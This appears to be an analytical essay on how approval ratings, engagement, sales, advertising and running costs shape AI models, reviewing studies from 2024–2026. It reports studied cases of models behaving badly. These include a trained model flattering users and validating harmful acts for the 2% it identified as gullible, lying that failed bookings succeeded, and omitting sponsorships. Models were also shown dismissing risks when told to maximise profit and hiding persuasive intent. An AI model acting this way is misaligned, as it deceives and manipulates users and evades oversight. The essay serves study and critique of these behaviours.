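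*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers sided with the user. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The comparison with human advisers is the better evidence, because a model that chose between the two verdicts at random would also have sided with the poster about half the time.

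In their 2025 preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report testing the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came out well before the April update (HH). The update exaggerated a tendency that was already common.

In the most realistic of the team's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. They talked to one of two chatbots, both running on GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Afterwards, people who had talked to the approving chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.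 Some called it "objective" or "honest".

A company would collect these responses as ratings and return visits, so a developer who rewarded them would be rewarding the chatbot that left people more stubborn. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. But their experiment compared a chatbot that took people's side with one instructed to call them immoral, and it is hardly surprising that people preferred the first. A developer's real choice is between more and less flattering versions of a balanced assistant. The team considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

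*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary AI model with the same model instructed to be more sycophantic, which is closer to the choice a firm faces. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person, and first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after chatting with the ordinary model, or after chatting with the more sycophantic version. The ordinary model already favoured the participant's leaning, giving 63% more arguments for it than against it. Yet people found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less keen to use it again, though the evidence for this is weak.

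Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already flatter people about as much as people like, which is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results. People may prefer agreement to condemnation and still dislike a chatbot that overdoes it. In that case, market pressure would discourage another model like HH but wouldn't reduce the ordinary level of flattery. Neither experiment included a chatbot slightly franker than today's, so we don't know whether a firm would lose customers by offering one.

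The two studies' findings differ more sharply on harm. After talking to the ordinary model, participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that AI advice would drive participants further apart. The more sycophantic model also brought people closer together, but by less. This is probably because the chatbots also supplied facts and arguments, and people discounted some of the slant. Cheng and colleagues had no group that went without AI, so they can't say whether a flattering chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

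The harm flattery does may depend heavily on the subject. A chatbot can give an investor new information about risk, but in a quarrel it has only one party's account. I expect flattery to do more damage in advice about quarrels, and the two sets of results are consistent with that, though no single study has tested it.

### Users whose approval is easy to win

Averages can hide what happens to a few people. Williams and colleagues asked what a model would learn if only a small minority of users rewarded harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, over repeated cycles on ratings from users simulated by a second model. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics.

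When every simulated user could be led to rate harmful replies highly, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few training cycles. It encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin before a stressful evening at work. When a booking system failed, the model told users that their booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and rated the good news highly.

The team then made only 2% of users in the personal conversations "gameable", meaning harmful validation would win their approval. The model also received notes about each user's character, much as a commercial chatbot may store memories of past conversations. It learned to validate harmful behaviour for the 2% and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. In one pair of tests, a man wrote the same message about losing his temper at work and at home. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised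 him for facing the problem and offered to help. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

An invented example shows why training leads to this solution. Suppose 98% of users rate a sound reply 0.8 and a harmful one 0.4, while the other 2% rate the sound reply 0.4 and the harmful one 0.9.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
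| Gives everyone the harmful reply | 0.410 |
| Gives everyone the sound reply | 0.792 |
| Gives each group the reply it prefers | 0.802 |

The gain from singling people out is only 0.01, but the reward includes no penalty for it. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The team also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than before training.

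The experiment used simulated users and a small model, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in commercial products. It does show that this can happen without the developer intending to exploit anyone. It requires a reward based on approval, some users who approve of harmful replies, and information that identifies those users. Companies are giving their models more information that could identify them. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI let its default model make more use of past chats, uploaded files and, where users connect it, their email. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noted that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

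### The case for "healthy engagement"

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when people return, it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This argument has some merit, because someone who comes back next week has had time to find out whether the advice worked, whereas a thumbs-up records a moment's pleasure. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily for the same reason.

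But people also return out of habit or loneliness. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots more, so the finding doesn't prove that heavy use harms anyone, but it makes heavy use a poor sign of benefit. HH, the version that OpenAI had to withdraw, also did well on daily return in its A/B test, but public complaints exposed a fault that this measure hadn't detected.

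Relying on subscriptions also gives a company less reason to prolong conversations than selling advertisements would. A ChatGPT subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages or a thousand, and each reply uses computing power that the company pays for, so a customer who gets a good answer and leaves is more profitable than one who chats all evening.

Subscriptions weaken the incentive to prolong conversations, but they leave a strong incentive to keep people coming back and to make them feel good about it. Subscribers who stop opening the app eventually cancel, and free users who never form the habit of using it are unlikely to start paying. Investors also value growth in the number of users.

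OpenAI's behaviour after the episode is mixed evidence of how far commercial goals shape its models. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural faults, including sycophancy, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. But the company had legal as well as reputational reasons to make such changes, since the family of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it that month.

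Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

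In December Altman declared a "code red" in response to Google. Schechner and colleagues report that he told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These included one-click ratings, the kind of data that had helped to produce HH. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits, which included a large rise in daily users on internal dashboards. He may have been right about the safeguards, but within eight months of withdrawing a model that it had trained too heavily on users' approval, the company returned to it under pressure from a competitor. This is the clearest evidence in the episode that commercial goals affect the choice of reward.

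### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Measurements from 2026 conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same sixty opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market. They read this as a sign that market forces aren't making sycophancy worse, although an opening reply is weak evidence of how a model behaves after an hour of conversation.

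*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for generation 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell back to 1.48 for 3.0. The rise was statistically clear but small overall, and it was concentrated in certain categories and model variants.

In *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, a Russian-language article for TechInsider, Vladimir Gubailovsky reports that Stanford researchers checked whether language models still had the weaknesses that earlier papers had found. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever invented references, but three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user. If that is right, developers have been much better at removing faults that annoy customers than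 at reducing this tendency, which many customers enjoy.

Part of the disagreement about sycophancy comes from how researchers use the word. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that it refers to quite different behaviours. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. It was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but ELEPHANT results show that the model is still substantially sycophantic when people ask for advice.

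Researchers have also concentrated on the forms of sycophancy that are easiest to check. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered models that openly give in to a user's factual error, while only five covered models that put the user's comfort first through warmth, reassurance or avoiding criticism. User ratings seem more likely to encourage this second kind. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which validating language mainly increased people's enjoyment of a chatbot, and another study in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic. A company could therefore improve its results on the most common tests while its chatbot still told people what they wanted to hear about themselves.

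## Do sales and advertising goals make models less honest?

When a company sells goods or advertising space through a chatbot, someone other than the user pays for the result, and their interests may differ from the user's. Experiments show that sales goals can make models less honest, mostly by changing what they emphasise or leave out and occasionally by leading them to make false statements. Most of these experiments changed a model's instructions, not its training. No public evidence shows that advertising revenue has altered the training of a major chatbot.

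### Training a model to win customers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train a model to win over an audience. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

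An OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, played the audience. It took on twenty characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and as each one it compared two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred, discarded the other, and trained the model to lower

−log p(preferred message | source text)

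This is the ordinary next-token loss, added up over the message, so the sales goal enters only through the choice of examples. The second method, text feedback, adds a term for each of the twenty comments:

−log p(comment | source text, both messages)

The comments contain information about which parts of a message worked, which a bare choice does not.

Training usually made the messages more competitive. Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained Llama's in 56.3% of comparisons after rejection fine-tuning and 55.9% after text feedback, where 50% would be a tie. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons after text feedback, but its sales pitches hardly improved under either method.

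El and Zou also had GPT-4o check every message for unwanted behaviour. The table gives the percentage of messages that it flagged.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
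| Populist language (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The rate rose in nine of the ten rows, but several of the large relative increases started from very low rates. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, or about five more pitches out of 1,024. The largest change was in Qwen's social media disinformation, which nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the same training but remained higher than Qwen's.

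The labels are also broader than they sound. "Disinformation" means any number or quantitative claim that is missing from the source. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. That is plainly an error, but a correct figure from elsewhere would count too. The populism check flags charged phrases such as "take back", which have more to do with rhetoric than honesty. Misrepresentation is closest to ordinary lying. One trained model praised the soft silicone of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone, and American consumer law prohibits deceptive claims of this kind.

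The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is by mixing results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama after text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. The increases for that version of Llama were 26.2% and 8.5%. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method. In the corrected pairs, harmful behavior still rises alongside the gains, but the rise that came with the best sales result was less than half what the abstract implies.

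It is less clear that competition caused the harm. Qwen's misrepresentation rose even though its pitches sold hardly any better. El and Zou report no comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the increase could come from fine-tuning itself. They repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose again, by 18% on average, and populist language rose by 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

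El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. For 49 products, 38 participants compared pitches Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is very close to the simulated result. The true uncertainty is larger than the paper reports, because the statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent although they came from only 38 people. Nobody bought anything, and participants saw only the pitches, so they had no way to notice a false claim.

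GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches as misrepresentation, so false claims can't explain most of people's preference for them. A developer might be able to discard the deceptive pitches during training and keep most of the gain in sales. El and Zou suggest research along these lines but did not try it. Firms also have some control over what their customers train. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's job to train GPT-4o mini for the election task but accepted their jobs for sales and social media.

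### Putting profit in the prompt

A firm can also change a model's behaviour by telling it to pursue profit. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models the role of financial assistant at Meridian, an invented maker of cleaning products. In each trial, the model reviewed one document that contained an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one example, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters. Some prompts included a paragraph that began "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability" and warned against both raising trivial matters and missing serious ones.

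The 3,600 trials included a second version of the profit instruction. The first version raised the share of judgements that accepted the reassurance and took no action by 6.8 percentage points. Recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. More than 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk, but the share that used financial arguments to dismiss it rose from 24% to 36%. At baseline, more than half had used financial arguments for escalating, such as that an investigation costs less than a lawsuit.

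Individual models varied widely around the average. The instruction raised risk-dismissing judgements by about 21 points in OpenAI's o4-mini and more than 15 in xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen. In a small follow-up, So set o4-mini to reason for longer, and its shift shrank from about 20 points to 3.

One could object that the models were just following instructions. In reply, So argues that models that were only obeying would have become more cautious when told equally forcefully to put safety first, but that instruction made no difference. This reply isn't decisive, because the models already recommended informing the board in three-quarters of cases without that instruction and may have had little room to become more cautious. Telling models to use "sound business judgment" had nearly the same effect as telling them to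 maximise profit, which suggests that ordinary management language can shift a model's advice.

The experiment shows that a business customer can get more permissive advice from a finished model with one paragraph of text. It can't show that commercial pressure altered how developers trained these models, because it changed no model's parameters. Training may still matter, since the same paragraph changed some models' advice a great deal and others' hardly at all, but So's results can't show which part of training would explain the difference.

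Wu, Liu and colleagues used a similar method to study sponsorship in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). They told 23 models to act as flight-booking assistants and to favour certain airlines that paid the company a commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, but eighteen models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers whose messages suggested they were well off, and 49% of the time to poorer customers.

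To find out what the models were responding to, the team varied the customer's wealth and the commission and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

P(sponsored flight) = σ(α − β × extra price / customer's wealth + γ × commission)

As before, σ turns a number into a probability. α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to the customer's cost, and γ is its sensitivity to what the company earns. Most models leaned strongly towards the sponsor and were somewhat sensitive to the customer's cost, but responded less consistently to the size of the commission. They seem to have followed the general instruction to favour sponsors without calculating how much the company would earn.

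In a second test, customers asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and the flight's price 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight in more favourable terms, but it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship.

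Instructions to protect the customer did not always help. When the team told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, the models often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. But *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that adding about thirty tokens of instruction from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them. This defence works only for users who suspect a bias, and it didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, such as the predatory loans that GPT-5.1 recommended in 71% of Wu and colleagues' trials.

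### Does sponsored advice change what people choose?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had promoted. The last column shows how accurately they identified the sponsored books, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

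| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

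Listing sponsored books first had little effect compared with random choice, which would have led to a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Instructing the chatbots to persuade had a large effect, and any reduction from labels was too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books, but their success was most closely associated with adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A reader who checked only the statements about the recommended book could therefore have missed this influence.

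It's harder to say whether this hurt anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the rest. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion produced real conviction. But only 30% to 39% of each group kept their book, and the swap is a crude measure of how well a book suits its reader. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the similar point about this line of research that which product a model or customer selects doesn't show how much the customer benefits. The stakes were also low, since a poorly chosen book does less harm than a bad loan.

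Instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book from 61% to 41%. That was still nearly twice the share for the search engine, and participants were only about half as good at spotting the promotion as they were without the instruction.

The experiment covered a single shopping session, so it can't show whether such influence grows or fades with repeated use. Salvi and colleagues note that people might come to trust the chatbot more over time or become more sceptical of it. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so a real advertiser could have more influence by matching books to each reader's tastes.

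### Advertising in ChatGPT

A company can show an advertisement beside a chatbot's answer without changing the answer, or a sponsor's payment can change the answer itself, as it did in the flight and book experiments. Advertising revenue could also change how a company trains its models, even if advertisers never influence individual replies. Most of the public evidence about ChatGPT concerns advertisements shown beside answers.

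OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Salvi and colleagues note that AI companies had earlier called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that sales had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

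OpenAI first showed advertisements in ChatGPT to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the more expensive plans have no advertisements, and that free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. When the programme expanded abroad, Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that advertisers in the United States can also reach people who haven't logged in. OpenAI said at launch that it would not show advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, or near conversations about subjects such as health and politics.

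OpenAI matches advertisements in ChatGPT to the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats and past reactions to advertisements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for advertisements with similar embeddings. The article adds that a language model post-trained by OpenAI also interprets the conversation and nominates candidate advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system then runs an auction.

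The advertising service runs separately from the system that writes the reply, so a fault in the service doesn't delay the answer. This separation also makes it harder for a sponsor to affect an answer by accident. OpenAI labels the advertisements and says that they don't influence what ChatGPT writes. It also says that advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never the conversations. But outsiders can't inspect how the systems work together, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* points out that nobody has audited the company's stated privacy principles.

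A newer advertising format is more like the book experiment. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced in September that the company was testing "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that users can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. Users choose to talk to a seller, and ChatGPT's own answer doesn't change. But a Sponsored Agent could use the same methods as the persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, where telling people about the sponsorship did little to weaken the effect.

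Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use people's chats with Meta AI to help choose the posts and advertisements they see on its apps, including Facebook and Instagram. Someone who discusses hiking with the assistant might later see advertisements for boots. Meta can profit from these conversations without changing the assistant's answers, but it gains a reason to want people to tell the assistant more about themselves.

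### Could advertising revenue change training?

OpenAI has already trained one language model to nominate candidate ads. It matters more whether revenue also affects the models that write the answers. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) quotes the company as saying that advertisements "do not influence the core organic model". No published evidence contradicts this, but outsiders can't confirm it because OpenAI doesn't disclose its reward signals or their weights.

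A firm that wanted to train a model to include advertisements in its answers could build on much existing research. *LLMAdBench* (2026) surveys this research, which includes a collection of 58,999 replies with embedded advertisements, scored separately for their value to the user and to the advertiser. Other researchers have adapted an open model to write search advertisements that attract clicks. In one study covered by the survey, users often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies that didn't disclose them. If that holds more widely, a firm that used ratings to decide whether to include advertising in its answers might see no sign of a problem.

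Even without sponsored answers, advertising could affect training by changing which user behaviour earns the most money. Longer conversations with subscribers bring in no extra money, but each extra message from a free user is another chance to show an advertisement. This adds a reason to reward frequent use, which had already influenced OpenAI's choice of a flattering model before it sold any advertising. However, the incentive may be narrower than a push for longer chats. Most campaigns in ChatGPT now use bids based on clicks or on results such as purchases, so an hour of conversation that never touches on anything for sale earns little. A developer responding to this incentive would favour replies that lead towards a purchase. Such replies could suggest a product where free advice would have been enough, without naming any sponsor.

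## How do costs and paying customers decide which models are trained, and for which tasks?

Every chatbot reply uses computing power that somebody has to pay for, so a developer that expects many users has to consider running costs before training a model. These costs mainly affect the model's size and training time, while paying customers have more influence on which tasks it is trained for.

### The most profitable model to train

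Hao and Merrill's theory of a profit-seeking developer combines costs and revenue in one formula:

π = ωt·f(q) − δt² − (6nd + 2nt)/E

As before, n is the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens, t the number of tokens sold, and E the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar buys. The other symbols describe profit and demand:

- π is profit in dollars.
- q is the model's quality, which rises as its next-token loss falls. The function f(q) describes how customers' willingness to pay depends on quality, and ω converts it into dollars per token.
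- δ is the amount by which the price of a token falls for each extra token the firm sells.

The price of a token is ωf(q) − δt, and revenue is that price times t. The last term is the computing cost. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and answering customers takes about two.

For a given model, profit is highest when the number of tokens sold is

t* = (ωf(q) − 2n/E) / 2δ

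When the firm sells one more token, it earns that token's price but has to lower the price of all the others. It should stop adding tokens when the extra revenue, ωf(q) − 2δt, falls to the cost of generating the token, 2n/E.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm could charge $10 per million tokens if it sold hardly any, that the price falls by $1 for each trillion tokens sold, and that generating a million tokens costs $2. The firm makes the most money by selling 4 trillion tokens at $6 per million, which leaves $16 million to cover training. Now suppose a larger model would raise the top price to $12 and the cost of generating a million tokens to $3. The firm would then do best by selling 4.5 trillion tokens at $7.50 per million, which leaves $20.25 million. The larger model is worth training only if it adds less than $4.25 million to the cost of training.

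How much a firm should spend on training depends on how fast f(q), the price a model can command, rises with its quality q. Hao and Merrill assume that each customer starts to pay once the model is good enough for their purposes, and that a better model can command a higher price because it is good enough for more customers. In their default version, f(q) is the logarithm of quality, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. In their most generous version, the price rises linearly with quality.

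Hao and Merrill compared their theory with practice using growth rates from the research group Epoch AI. Each year, a dollar bought 1.37 times as much computing as the year before, and better methods made training three times as efficient. At these rates, the most profitable training budget in the default version of their theory can grow by a factor of at most about 4.11 (3 × 1.37) a year. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown faster, by a factor of five a year, and they conclude from this gap that current budgets exceed what profit would justify.

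This comparison mixes units, because the limit of 4.11 applies to dollars and the fivefold growth is in arithmetic operations, which get cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, which is below the limit. The growth rates therefore don't show that firms train more than profit would justify, even in the default version. Nor do they show that the budgets are profitable, since the theory limits how fast spending can grow, and a firm could stay within that limit while losing money every year.

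The result also depends on a supply of new data. If a firm has already used all the text it can get, the most profitable training budget shrinks as chips become cheaper, and growth of 3.5 times a year would be far too fast.

Unlike the monopolist in the theory, real firms pay for some of their data, including licensed text and tasks that experts write for them. They also have competitors, which could raise or lower their training budgets. Competition pushes prices down, which leaves less money for training, but a firm that trains less than its rivals may lose all its customers.

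### Why firms train small models for longer

A developer can often reach the same quality with a large model and a moderate amount of data, or with a smaller model and much more data. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, identify the combination that makes training cheapest, at around 20 training tokens per parameter. They leave out the cost of answering users. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added it. For a chosen level of quality, they looked for the n and d that minimise

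6nd + 2nt

where t is now the number of tokens that the model will process for its users over its lifetime, counting both questions and answers.

This example compares two models that are assumed to be equally good, one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and the other with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Training takes 5.88 × 10²³ operations for the large model and 7.2 × 10²³, or 22% more, for the small one. But each token for a user takes 140 billion operations on the large model and only 16 billion on the small one. The small model saves 124 billion operations per token, so it makes up for its extra training after about 1.1 trillion tokens. The table gives the total for training and use, in units of 10²³ operations.

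| Tokens processed for users | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 1.1 trillion | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 trillion | 19.9 | 8.8 |

A service that handled 10 billion tokens a day would pass the break-even point in under four months.

The Chinchilla formula roughly supports the assumption of equal quality, predicting a loss of 1.94 for the large model and 1.95 for the small one. However, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of different sizes and found that a formula based only on ordinary amounts of data overestimates the benefit of very long training. The small model would therefore probably need even more data to match the large one, so the break-even point would come later. The general argument still holds, because their models kept improving with more data, even up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though they trained only their smallest model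 that far.

Sardana and colleagues recommend that a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use, instead train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. This reduces the total computation for training and use by 28%. They note that Meta gave lower running costs as a reason for the small size of its original LLaMA models.

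A developer has to choose a model's size before anybody uses it, so a forecast of demand influences even pretraining. The demand need not come from paying customers. Sardana and colleagues' formula contains no price, and a charity that offered a free chatbot to millions of people would have the same reason as a company to train a small model for a long time. A laboratory that trained a model only to publish the results would not have that reason.

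Hao and Merrill's theory includes running costs but doesn't capture this effect, because they simplify the relation between parameters, data and quality so that extra data can never make up for missing parameters. Under that assumption, the most profitable model always has the same balance of parameters and data, however many customers it has.

Developers also compete on what each completed task costs the customer. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, one of the few concrete product figures in the filing (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

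### Practising paid work

Hao and Merrill represent quality by a single number, so their theory can't explain why a firm would improve a model's spreadsheet skills before its poetry. Firms make much of that choice in post-training, when they decide which training environments to build or buy. A training environment is a simulated task with an automatic grader, in which a model practises and receives rewards.

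For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell environments. They explain that an environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files or applications those actions affect. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In a typical coding task, the model tries to fix a known bug in a program, and the grader runs tests to check whether the bug is gone. In an office task, the model may have to produce a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution.

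The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A simple version subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If two of 64 attempts succeed and earn one point each, the average is about 0.03, so each success counts as +0.97 and each failure as −0.03. If all 64 attempts fail or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. A laboratory may discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so demand for harder tasks grows as models improve.

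The tasks are expensive to make. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 each, and up to $20,000 for rare, complex software tasks. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack, the workplace messaging service. Buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online.

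Many of the tasks need specialists, such as accountants, doctors and lawyers, to design them, write reference solutions and draw up rubrics (lists of grading criteria). Mercor, which recruits such specialists, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that, or some $560 million, came from developers of AI models. Sacra's *Mercor*, a market-research profile, estimates that revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. These gross figures include the money Mercor passes on to its contractors, and they cover all kinds of expert work, not just training environments.

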